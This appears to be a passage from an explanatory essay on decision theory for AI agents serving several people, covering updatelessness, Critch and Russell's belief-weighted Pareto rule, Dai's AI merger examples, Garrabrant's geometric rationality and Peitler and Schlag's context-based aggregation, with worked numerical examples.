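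### Advising an agent or designing one

Soares and Fallenstein observe that causal decision theory recommends paying the blackmailer once the virus is out, but also recommends building agents that would refuse. This suggests that we can reconcile updating and updateless theories by using updating theories to decide what an agent should do in its present situation and updateless theories to decide what kind of agent to build.

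Some defenders of updatelessness reject the truce. They argue that to compare two decision procedures, we have to run each through the whole problem, including both heads and tails. We can't start after tails and ignore how the agent got there. They also say that an agent is more than a series of unrelated decisions. Its decisions should serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't make the agent that sees tails work against the agent that sees heads.

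The argument about purpose depends on a premise that DiGiovanni denies. If the agent's purpose is to make the actual world better, refusing Omega after tails doesn't work against any agent that exists. The argument about comparing procedures is more convincing as an account of design, but it doesn't establish that any single design is best. Someone has to supply an updateless agent's prior, and the agent that does best in a world full of Omegas does badly in one full of No-megas.

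The practical question for AI is often how to design the agent. A developer chooses the decision rule before most of the relevant coins have landed, and so actually has the earlier perspective that DiGiovanni's agent never has. DiGiovanni accepts commitments made in advance, so the two sides could agree that the developer should specify an agent that sticks to good policies for future coins. They would still disagree about coins that had already landed when the developer wrote the rule. The developer's beliefs at that time would be a less arbitrary prior than total ignorance, but they would still contain mistakes that the agent might need to correct.

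*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the reason to pay is something like cooperation with one's past self, separate from decision theory. Keeping to a policy then resembles keeping a promise, which helps distinguish Omega's game from the hospital's coin toss. Bob has a complaint if the AI breaks its plan after he wins the toss, whereas an AI that refuses to pay Omega lets down only an earlier self, or one that never existed.

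### Tossing a coin for the dose

When there is no predictor, an agent that averages the values of outcomes has no use for updatelessness. Let v be the value it puts on who gets the dose in a given state. A policy π is then worth

½ · v(π(heads)) + ½ · v(π(tails))

Each term depends on what the agent does in only one state, so choosing the best action in each state separately gives the best policy. Updating therefore makes no difference, and the toss and the outright gift are still equally good.

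An agent that applies the square-root rule to people's expectations can't divide the problem like this. If a and b are Ann's and Bob's utilities in each state, the policy is worth

√(½a(heads) + ½a(tails)) + √(½b(heads) + ½b(tails))

Treating Bob after tails is now worth more if the agent would have treated Ann after heads. Updating matters here because the agent's own values connect the two states, as Omega does in the mugging.

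The table shows what each kind of agent does with the dose, assuming that the agent describes outcomes only by who gets treated and that any coin toss after the first carries a very small penalty.

| | Updates after the toss | Does not update |
|---|---|---|
| **Averages the values of outcomes** | Indifferent between the toss and an outright gift | Indifferent between the toss and an outright gift |
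| **Values the distribution of expectations** | Tosses, then tosses again, without end | Tosses once and abides by the result |

The agent in the bottom left is the AI that keeps tossing its coin. It could stop if it counted an honoured chance as part of the outcome, as Bradley and Stefánsson propose, but then it would be judging outcomes by more than who gets treated. The agent in the bottom right still judges policies from before the first toss. From that point of view, further tosses would at best keep the chances equal, and they would have some downside.

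Dai's revision of the original rule also matters for the agent in the bottom right. If the agent chose its response to each result separately, without knowing what it would have done after the other, treating Ann and treating Bob would look equally good both times. It might then treat Ann whether the coin landed heads or tails, which would give Bob no chance of treatment. An agent that chooses both responses together avoids this. The draw stays fair even if the agent hears a forecast of the toss, as long as it doesn't use the forecast to choose which patient wins on heads.

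Updateless decision theory is compatible with either row. Its usual formula belongs in the top row because it adds up the utilities of separate histories, weighted by probability. But Dai's 2009 post also allows a more general utility function that takes a whole list of histories at once. Such a function can rank "Ann after heads, Bob after tails" above "Ann after both", and an agent with that ranking will prefer to toss the coin. Dai's rule doesn't supply this preference, so a developer who wants it has to build it into the utility function.

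Being updateless therefore does not by itself make an agent value fair chances. If Ann would get a biscuit with the dose, an updateless agent that averages the values of outcomes will give her the dose however the coin lands. Its policy never included giving Bob a chance, so it has no such plan to abandon.

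## AI agents that act for several people: results since 2017

An updateless agent needs a prior. If it serves two people who disagree about the facts, its developer could average their priors, or could use each person's own beliefs to work out what is good for that person. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) derived what the second approach requires. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) restated the result for any agent that follows a policy, whether a robot or a corporation. They call the people or groups that the agent serves its principals.

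### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will decide who gets it. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total if red | Total if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
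| Share the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 | 30 | 30 |

By their own beliefs, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from letting the colour decide, so both prefer it to sharing.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. It looks at the cake, updates everyone's expectations, and then maximises r times Alice's expected utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, the colour doesn't affect what either of them would get from eating it, so the robot faces the same choice whether the cake is red or green. It gives everything to Bob if r is below ⅓, shares if r is between ⅓ and ⅔, and gives everything to Alice if r is above ⅔. Options tie only at the two boundaries, where the robot could let the colour decide. At r = ⅓, for example, it could share a red cake and give a green one to Bob, but Alice would then expect only 18.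 Every fixed weighting leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

### How the weights move

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expectation without lowering another's. Critch's derivation starts from the fact that such a policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expectations before the agent has observed anything:

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

Here E₁ uses the first principal's beliefs and E₂ uses the second's. Each expectation is a sum over everything the agent might observe, so the agent can work out its best response to each possible history separately. After history h, it chooses the action a that maximises

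w₁ · P₁(h) · E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ · P₂(h) · E₂[U₂ | h, a]

where P₁(h) is the probability that the first principal's beliefs gave to those observations, given what the agent had done. The agent judges how well an action serves each principal by that principal's own updated beliefs. It also multiplies each principal's weight by how well that principal predicted what it has seen.

In the cake example, the weights start at 1:1. Alice gave a red cake a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so if the cake is red, the weights become 9:1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the weights become 1:9 and Bob gets the whole cake. If two principals have the same beliefs, their weights are always multiplied by the same number, so the ratio stays the same and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

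Small disagreements can have large effects when the agent makes many observations. Suppose the robot receives a new cake every day. Alice thinks each one has a 60% chance of being red, whatever the colours of the others, and Bob thinks 40%. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. The robot shares the cake unless one weight is more than twice the other. Once there have been two more red cakes than green, the ratio is 2.25:1 and Alice gets everything, and once there have been ten more red than green, the ratio is about 58:1.

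### Losing everything over a wrong prediction

Critch interprets this behaviour in two ways. In the first, the machine settles bets between its principals. In the second, it behaves as if a hidden fact determined both how the world works and whose utility function is right to pursue, and treats a red cake as evidence about that fact. Critch finds the second interpretation a bit unnatural, since people usually consider it an error to mix "is" and "ought" in this way. A red cake is not evidence that Alice's enjoyment matters nine times as much as Bob's, so a defence of the policy has to rely on the first interpretation.

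That defence is fairly strong for a single cake. Bob knew the terms and wanted them, and the utility of 0 already reflects how bad getting nothing is for him. If he had made the same bet with Alice directly and lost, nobody would expect the friend holding the stakes to give him half back.

But the agreement is also spurious unanimity, like the gamble G that Ann and Bob both wanted. The bet lowers the total from 40 to 30 whatever the colour. Alice gains from it only if red has a probability above ⅔, and Bob only if red has a probability below ⅓, so no shared belief could make both want it. A judge who evaluates ex post, with a single set of probabilities, would tell the robot to share.

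An ordinary bet also has a fixed stake. Under Critch's rule, the principals stake their influence over all the machine's later decisions, and almost anything it observes can count for or against them. In the example of the daily cakes, Alice and Bob are each certain about the odds, so whichever of them is wrong eventually loses almost all influence. If instead Alice gives a 90% probability to "60% of cakes are red" and 10% to "40% are red", and Bob gives the reverse, the ratio of their weights can never exceed 9:1, however many cakes arrive. If most of the cakes are red, Bob still won't get any, but the robot will favour him whenever something matters to him more than nine times as much as it does to Alice. How much a principal can lose therefore depends on how much probability they give to the other's view.

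Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and don't want to revise their own. If Bob is confident because he has seen the baker's order book, Alice should want to know what is in it, and Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return for such information. He also lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem, and the cake example shows how serious it is. Suppose the robot can learn Alice's and Bob's beliefs only by asking, and each can either tell the truth or claim to think both colours equally likely. Each cell gives Alice's expectation and then Bob's, based on their true beliefs.

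| | Bob tells the truth | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice tells the truth** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice claims 50%** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

If only Bob pretends to be unsure, a red cake changes the weights to 0.9:0.5, which is less than 2:1, so the robot shares the cake. A green cake changes them to 0.1:0.5, and Bob gets all of it. Pretending therefore protects him from losing the bet while keeping his chance to win. Each person does better by pretending, whatever the other does. But if both pretend, they share every cake and lose the gain that made the bet attractive.

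Critch and Russell want to make shared AI systems, such as an office assistant for a whole team or a security system for several countries, more appealing than separate ones. They hope that nations which can agree on a joint system will have less reason to race each other. But they note that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled. This is much harder to assume of a country than of someone who has lost a bet over a piece of cake. A country whose weight in the system's decisions has fallen to a fiftieth of its rival's has a strong reason to leave and build the separate system that the agreement was meant to prevent.

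The theorem shows what principals give up, by their own beliefs, if the machine does not settle their bets, but it doesn't show that they should want it to settle all of them. The machine has little reason to refuse a bet when the stakes are small and the principals could have made it themselves. But if a principal depends on the machine for necessities, it seems better to guarantee everyone a minimum share. Each principal would then expect slightly less, but would be partly insured against being the one who is wrong.

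### Machines that would refuse to merge

Wei Dai found a related difficulty nine years earlier. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs might cooperate by merging, as companies sometimes do. They would create a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals and give it their resources, which would spare them from bargaining and enforcing contracts. That September, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) gave two examples of AIs that would reject such a merger if the new AI had to follow standard decision theory.

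In one example, two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs $1, which is worth 2 units of utility to them, and the contents of the safe are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree on what it is. Separately, each would try its own guess, because the expected gain of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 exceeds the 2 units spent. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 0.45, expect to gain only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe alone. The original AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

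As with the cake, the two AIs can't both be right, because a guess is worth its dollar only if its probability is above ⅔, and two different combinations can't both be that likely. So the merged AI is not foolish to be cautious, but its caution gives neither creator a reason to build it.

In Dai's other example, the two AIs agree about the facts. One wants to turn at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and the other wants to turn at least 60% into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both fail if they fight a destructive war or divide the universe equally. If they merge by building an AI that maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If paperclips have a 51% chance and staples 49%, the staple AI would get nothing from the merger, so it refuses.

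Both AIs might accept a merged AI that tossed a coin to choose between their goals. But, as with the last dose, an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both outcomes. Dai concludes that standard decision theory was made for individuals and doesn't suit AIs that represent groups.

Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem. With weights of 49 for paperclips and 51 for staples, the two goals score the same, but so does every lottery between them, so the merged AI could still make paperclips without holding a lottery. Critch acknowledges that such ties can prevent his rule from picking out one particular pair of expectations, and suggests changing the utility functions slightly to remove them.

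The two AIs could also toss a coin they both trust and then build an AI that pursues the winner's goal. That AI can follow expected utility theory perfectly, because the fair procedure is over before it is built. This works for a single merger between AIs that can still choose what to build. It is less useful for an office assistant that is already running and must keep making fair choices among team members.

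### The couple who might move to California

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, goes further than Dai and proposes a standard of rationality that drops the independence axiom. The name covers several methods that tend to maximise a geometric average instead of an ordinary one. When an agent acts for two people, the score of a plan is

E[U₁]^w₁ × E[U₂]^w₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the geometric mean applied ex ante, and it ranks plans in the same order as the product of the two expectations. Economists know it as the Nash bargaining solution. Each person's utility counts from what that person would have if the two failed to agree. Doubling all of one person's numbers doubles the score of every plan, so the ranking stays the same, and nobody has to compare the two people's units.

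Garrabrant illustrates the idea with a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California. He would like that much better than either city, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't.

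| Place | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.204 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Without California, Boston wins by 0.28 to 0.204. With an 80% chance of California, the couple compare two plans:

- California, otherwise Atlanta: Alice expects 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 and Bob expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.868. The product is 0.382.
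- California, otherwise Boston: Alice expects 0.4 and Bob expects 0.94. The product is 0.376.

So they plan on Atlanta. Moving from Boston to Atlanta always gives Alice 0.2 more and Bob 0.36 less, which is worthwhile only if a unit for her counts at least 1.8 times as much as a unit for him. The geometric rule weights a small gain in inverse proportion to what the person already expects. Without California, Alice's units count 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75 times as much as Bob's, just below that threshold. Under the Atlanta plan, they count 0.868 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 1.97 times as much, which is above it. This rule shifts weight towards the person who expects less, unlike Critch's machine, which shifts it towards the principal who predicted better.

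The couple's fallback changes gradually with the chance of California. If that chance is below about 7%, they plan on Boston, and if it is above about 73%, they plan on Atlanta. In between, they do best by planning to draw lots between the two cities.

These preferences violate both independence and state dominance. If Bob gets the offer, both plans lead to the same place. If he doesn't, one plan leads to Boston, which the couple rank higher on its own, yet they choose the other plan. A couple who added their utilities, or who applied the geometric mean ex post, would plan on Boston whatever the chance of California.

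### Why nobody can charge them for switching

A standard argument against such preferences is that a trader could exploit them. Suppose the couple start with the Boston plan, and the trader charges a small fee to change it to the Atlanta plan, which scores higher. Then the offer falls through, and the trader asks for another small fee to send them to Boston after all. If they choose afresh, they compare 0.28 with 0.204 and pay again, so they have paid twice to return to their original plan.

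An updateless couple pay only the first fee. When the offer falls through, they judge the second trade as part of a complete policy. Accepting it would return them to "California, otherwise Boston", which scores 0.376 before the fee is subtracted, while their current policy scores 0.382. They therefore decline, and the trader has nothing else to offer them.

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) defends this kind of response in general. An agent that gives up separability and always keeps to its plan can violate independence without being exploited for money. The essay draws on Garrabrant's claim, made in a comment, that every argument for expected utility assumes people stop caring about possible worlds once an observation has ruled them out. It then treats updating and the independence axiom as formally the same, which is too strong, because a couple who added up their utilities could also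 be updateless and would satisfy independence while planning on Boston. Updatelessness explains how Alice and Bob can keep to the Atlanta plan, but it doesn't give them a reason to adopt it.

In the comments on the essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a dilemma for anyone who keeps to a plan in this way. Either she acts against her preferences when she chooses, or she has changed them to fit the plan, which does not defend her original preferences. The essay's author replies that an agent can have preferences about a whole course of events, and that these need not change as events unfold. This reply fits the couple quite well, because they rank complete plans in the same order before and after the bad news.

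Bob can still complain that he has just lost the job he wanted most and must now move to the city he likes least, because he once had a good chance of something better. A couple who cared about how each of them actually ends up would let him have Boston. Unlike the mother's toss in Machina's example, Bob's job search was never meant to decide where the couple would live.

Alice has a better answer if they agreed on the plan in advance. She accepted California in most cases in return for Atlanta in the rest, and she would have kept her side of the bargain. But Garrabrant also applies the argument to a couple who didn't discuss Atlanta or Boston until the offer fell through, and who follow the plan they would have made if they had thought about it earlier. Without a promise to appeal to, Alice has to say that the chance itself benefited Bob, although nothing came of it.

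### Compensation

If Bob could compensate Alice, they would not need to go to Atlanta. Boston gives Alice a utility of 0.4 and Bob 0.7. Suppose he can transfer some of his utility to her without loss, perhaps by paying for her to visit Atlanta or by doing more of the housework. A transfer of 0.25 would leave her at 0.65 and him at 0.45, and both would be better off than in Atlanta. Some loss in the transfer is also acceptable. Bob can give up as much as 0.36 before Boston becomes worse for him than Atlanta, and Alice needs only 0.2, so both can be better off in Boston if more than about 56% of what he gives up reaches her.

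If the couple could transfer benefits without loss, they should always choose the place with the largest total and divide the benefits separately. They would then never choose Atlanta, and the trader's argument wouldn't arise. Garrabrant made the example a major life decision so that the couple would have no obvious way to compensate each other efficiently. Assuming this is fair for a marriage or an indivisible dose of a drug, but less so for many AI systems. An assistant that serves several departments of a company can usually make up for an unfavourable decision with money, computing time or a better place in the queue, and its developers should look for such compensation before they give up the independence axiom.

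### Utilities that depend on the facts

Another reply is that the couple have ordinary preferences about more detailed outcomes. "Atlanta after Bob missed the job" is a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never a job", so the couple can value the two differently and still maximise expected utility.

For any one set of probabilities, they hardly need the extra detail. Their plan is Pareto-optimal, so by the result that Critch starts from, it maximises some sum with fixed weights. If each unit for Alice counts 1.97 times as much as a unit for Bob, California scores 1.79, Atlanta 1.52 and Boston 1.49. A couple who used these weights throughout would go to California if they had the offer and to Atlanta if they didn't, and they would satisfy every axiom.

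The conflict appears only when the probabilities change. If the chance of California had been 5%, the couple would have planned on Boston, even though a rejection would have left them in the same position, with no offer for Bob and two cities remaining. Their utilities would therefore have to depend on how likely the offer had been, as well as on whether it came. Broome treated unfairness this way, and Bradley and Stefánsson did the same with honoured chances.

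*On The Independence Axiom* raises the familiar objection that such descriptions can excuse any behaviour. If the couple accept Broome's restriction in reply, they must argue directly that Bob's lost chance gives them a reason to favour Alice. Many people will think it does if he agreed to the plan, but not if he never heard of it.

### Which lost possibilities count

Once the couple count one thing that didn't happen, they have to decide what else to count. Alice may have turned down a job in Atlanta years ago, and Bob may have narrowly missed a scholarship at school. Under Harsanyi's "great lottery of life", they would also count everything that might have happened to either of them at birth. Whoever wants to win the argument has a reason to look for good chances the other lost.

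The choice affects more than close cases. *Respecting your local preferences* is the subject of a small model of one person with two aims, in *respecting your local preferences*. She divides her time between playing video games and pressing a button that might save the world. There are five possible worlds, which count equally, and the button is five times as effective in the fifth as in the first. The part of her that wants to save the world has two thirds of the bargaining power, and the part that wants to play games has one third. The geometric rule gives these shares of her time to the button:

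| World | Each world on its own | All five worlds together | Only the first three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 0% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | – |
| 5 | 67% | 100% | – |

Bargaining over all five worlds together is better for both parts than bargaining in each world separately. The button's total effect rises from 10 to 12, in units of the first world's button, and the time for games from 1⅔ to 2. But if she is actually in the second world, she never presses the button if the fourth and fifth worlds count and presses it 83% of the time if they don't, and she can't find the right answer by looking more closely at the world she is in.

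*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example by the economist David Pearce to explain another reason unavailable options can matter. Five children in a kindergarten are affected by a choice between options x and y. Under x, four of them each have 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, and the fifth dies of an illness that y would cure. A planner who knew only that four of the five prefer x would probably choose it. To see how little those four would gain, the planner has to compare the extra toy with something much worse for them, such as dying, even though that is not an available option.

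Peitler and Schlag keep expected utility theory, the Pareto principle and equal treatment of individuals. They use what is in effect the coin toss for the last dose to prove that the Nash solution is incompatible with expected utility theory. Instead, they propose setting each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adding up the scaled values. One version sets the scale using only the options currently available, and the other uses every option possible in the setting. In the couple's example, the result depends heavily on which options are included. The last row adds Alaska, which is worth 0 to Alice and 0.34 to Bob.

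| Places that set the scale | Atlanta | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta and Boston | 1 | 1 |
| Atlanta, Boston and California | 1 | 0.55 |
| Atlanta, Boston, California and Alaska | 1 | 1.21 |

Adding California favours Atlanta for Peitler and Schlag, as it does under the geometric rule, but for a different reason. Garrabrant counts an 80% chance of California as a benefit that Bob has already had. Peitler and Schlag look at the range of what Bob could hope for, and with California included, Boston is only a little more than halfway up that range. They would give California the same weight if the chance of the offer had been 1%.

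If the offer falls through and only the available options set the scale, Atlanta and Boston become equally good, so the couple's ranking changes with the news. If every possible option sets the scale, Atlanta stays ahead, and the couple don't have to remember a plan. Peitler and Schlag recommend the second version for policymakers, partly because it keeps a series of decisions consistent. But under that version, including Alaska among the possible options can lead the couple to choose Boston, even though neither of them would ever choose to live in Alaska. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who is free to tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice. Whoever writes the list of options for an AI could do the same.

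The geometric rule has a similar problem, because it measures utilities relative to what people would get without an agreement. Suppose living apart would be worse for Alice than originally assumed, so that all her utilities rise by 0.2. The Atlanta plan now scores 0.556 and the Boston plan 0.564, so Alice no longer gets her preferred Atlanta plan, because separation would be worse for her. An AI that follows the rule will favour principals who have less to lose if there is no agreement, and Critch expects people to exaggerate how well they could do on their own.

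With three or more principals, the result can depend on who bargains as a unit. Suppose Alice, Bob and their neighbour Carol share a robot and must choose between two schedules for it. Under the first, the product of Alice's and Bob's utilities is 0.3 and Carol gets 0.8. Under the second, the product is 0.4 and Carol gets 0.5. If the three bargain as individuals, the first schedule wins because the product of all three utilities is higher, at 0.24 to 0.2. But if Alice and Bob bargain with Carol as a single household, and could reach a product of 0.2 without her, the robot subtracts 0.2 from their product before multiplying by Carol's utility. The second schedule then wins by 0.1 to 0.08, which leaves Carol worse off. The robot's designer therefore has to decide whether it serves three people or two households.
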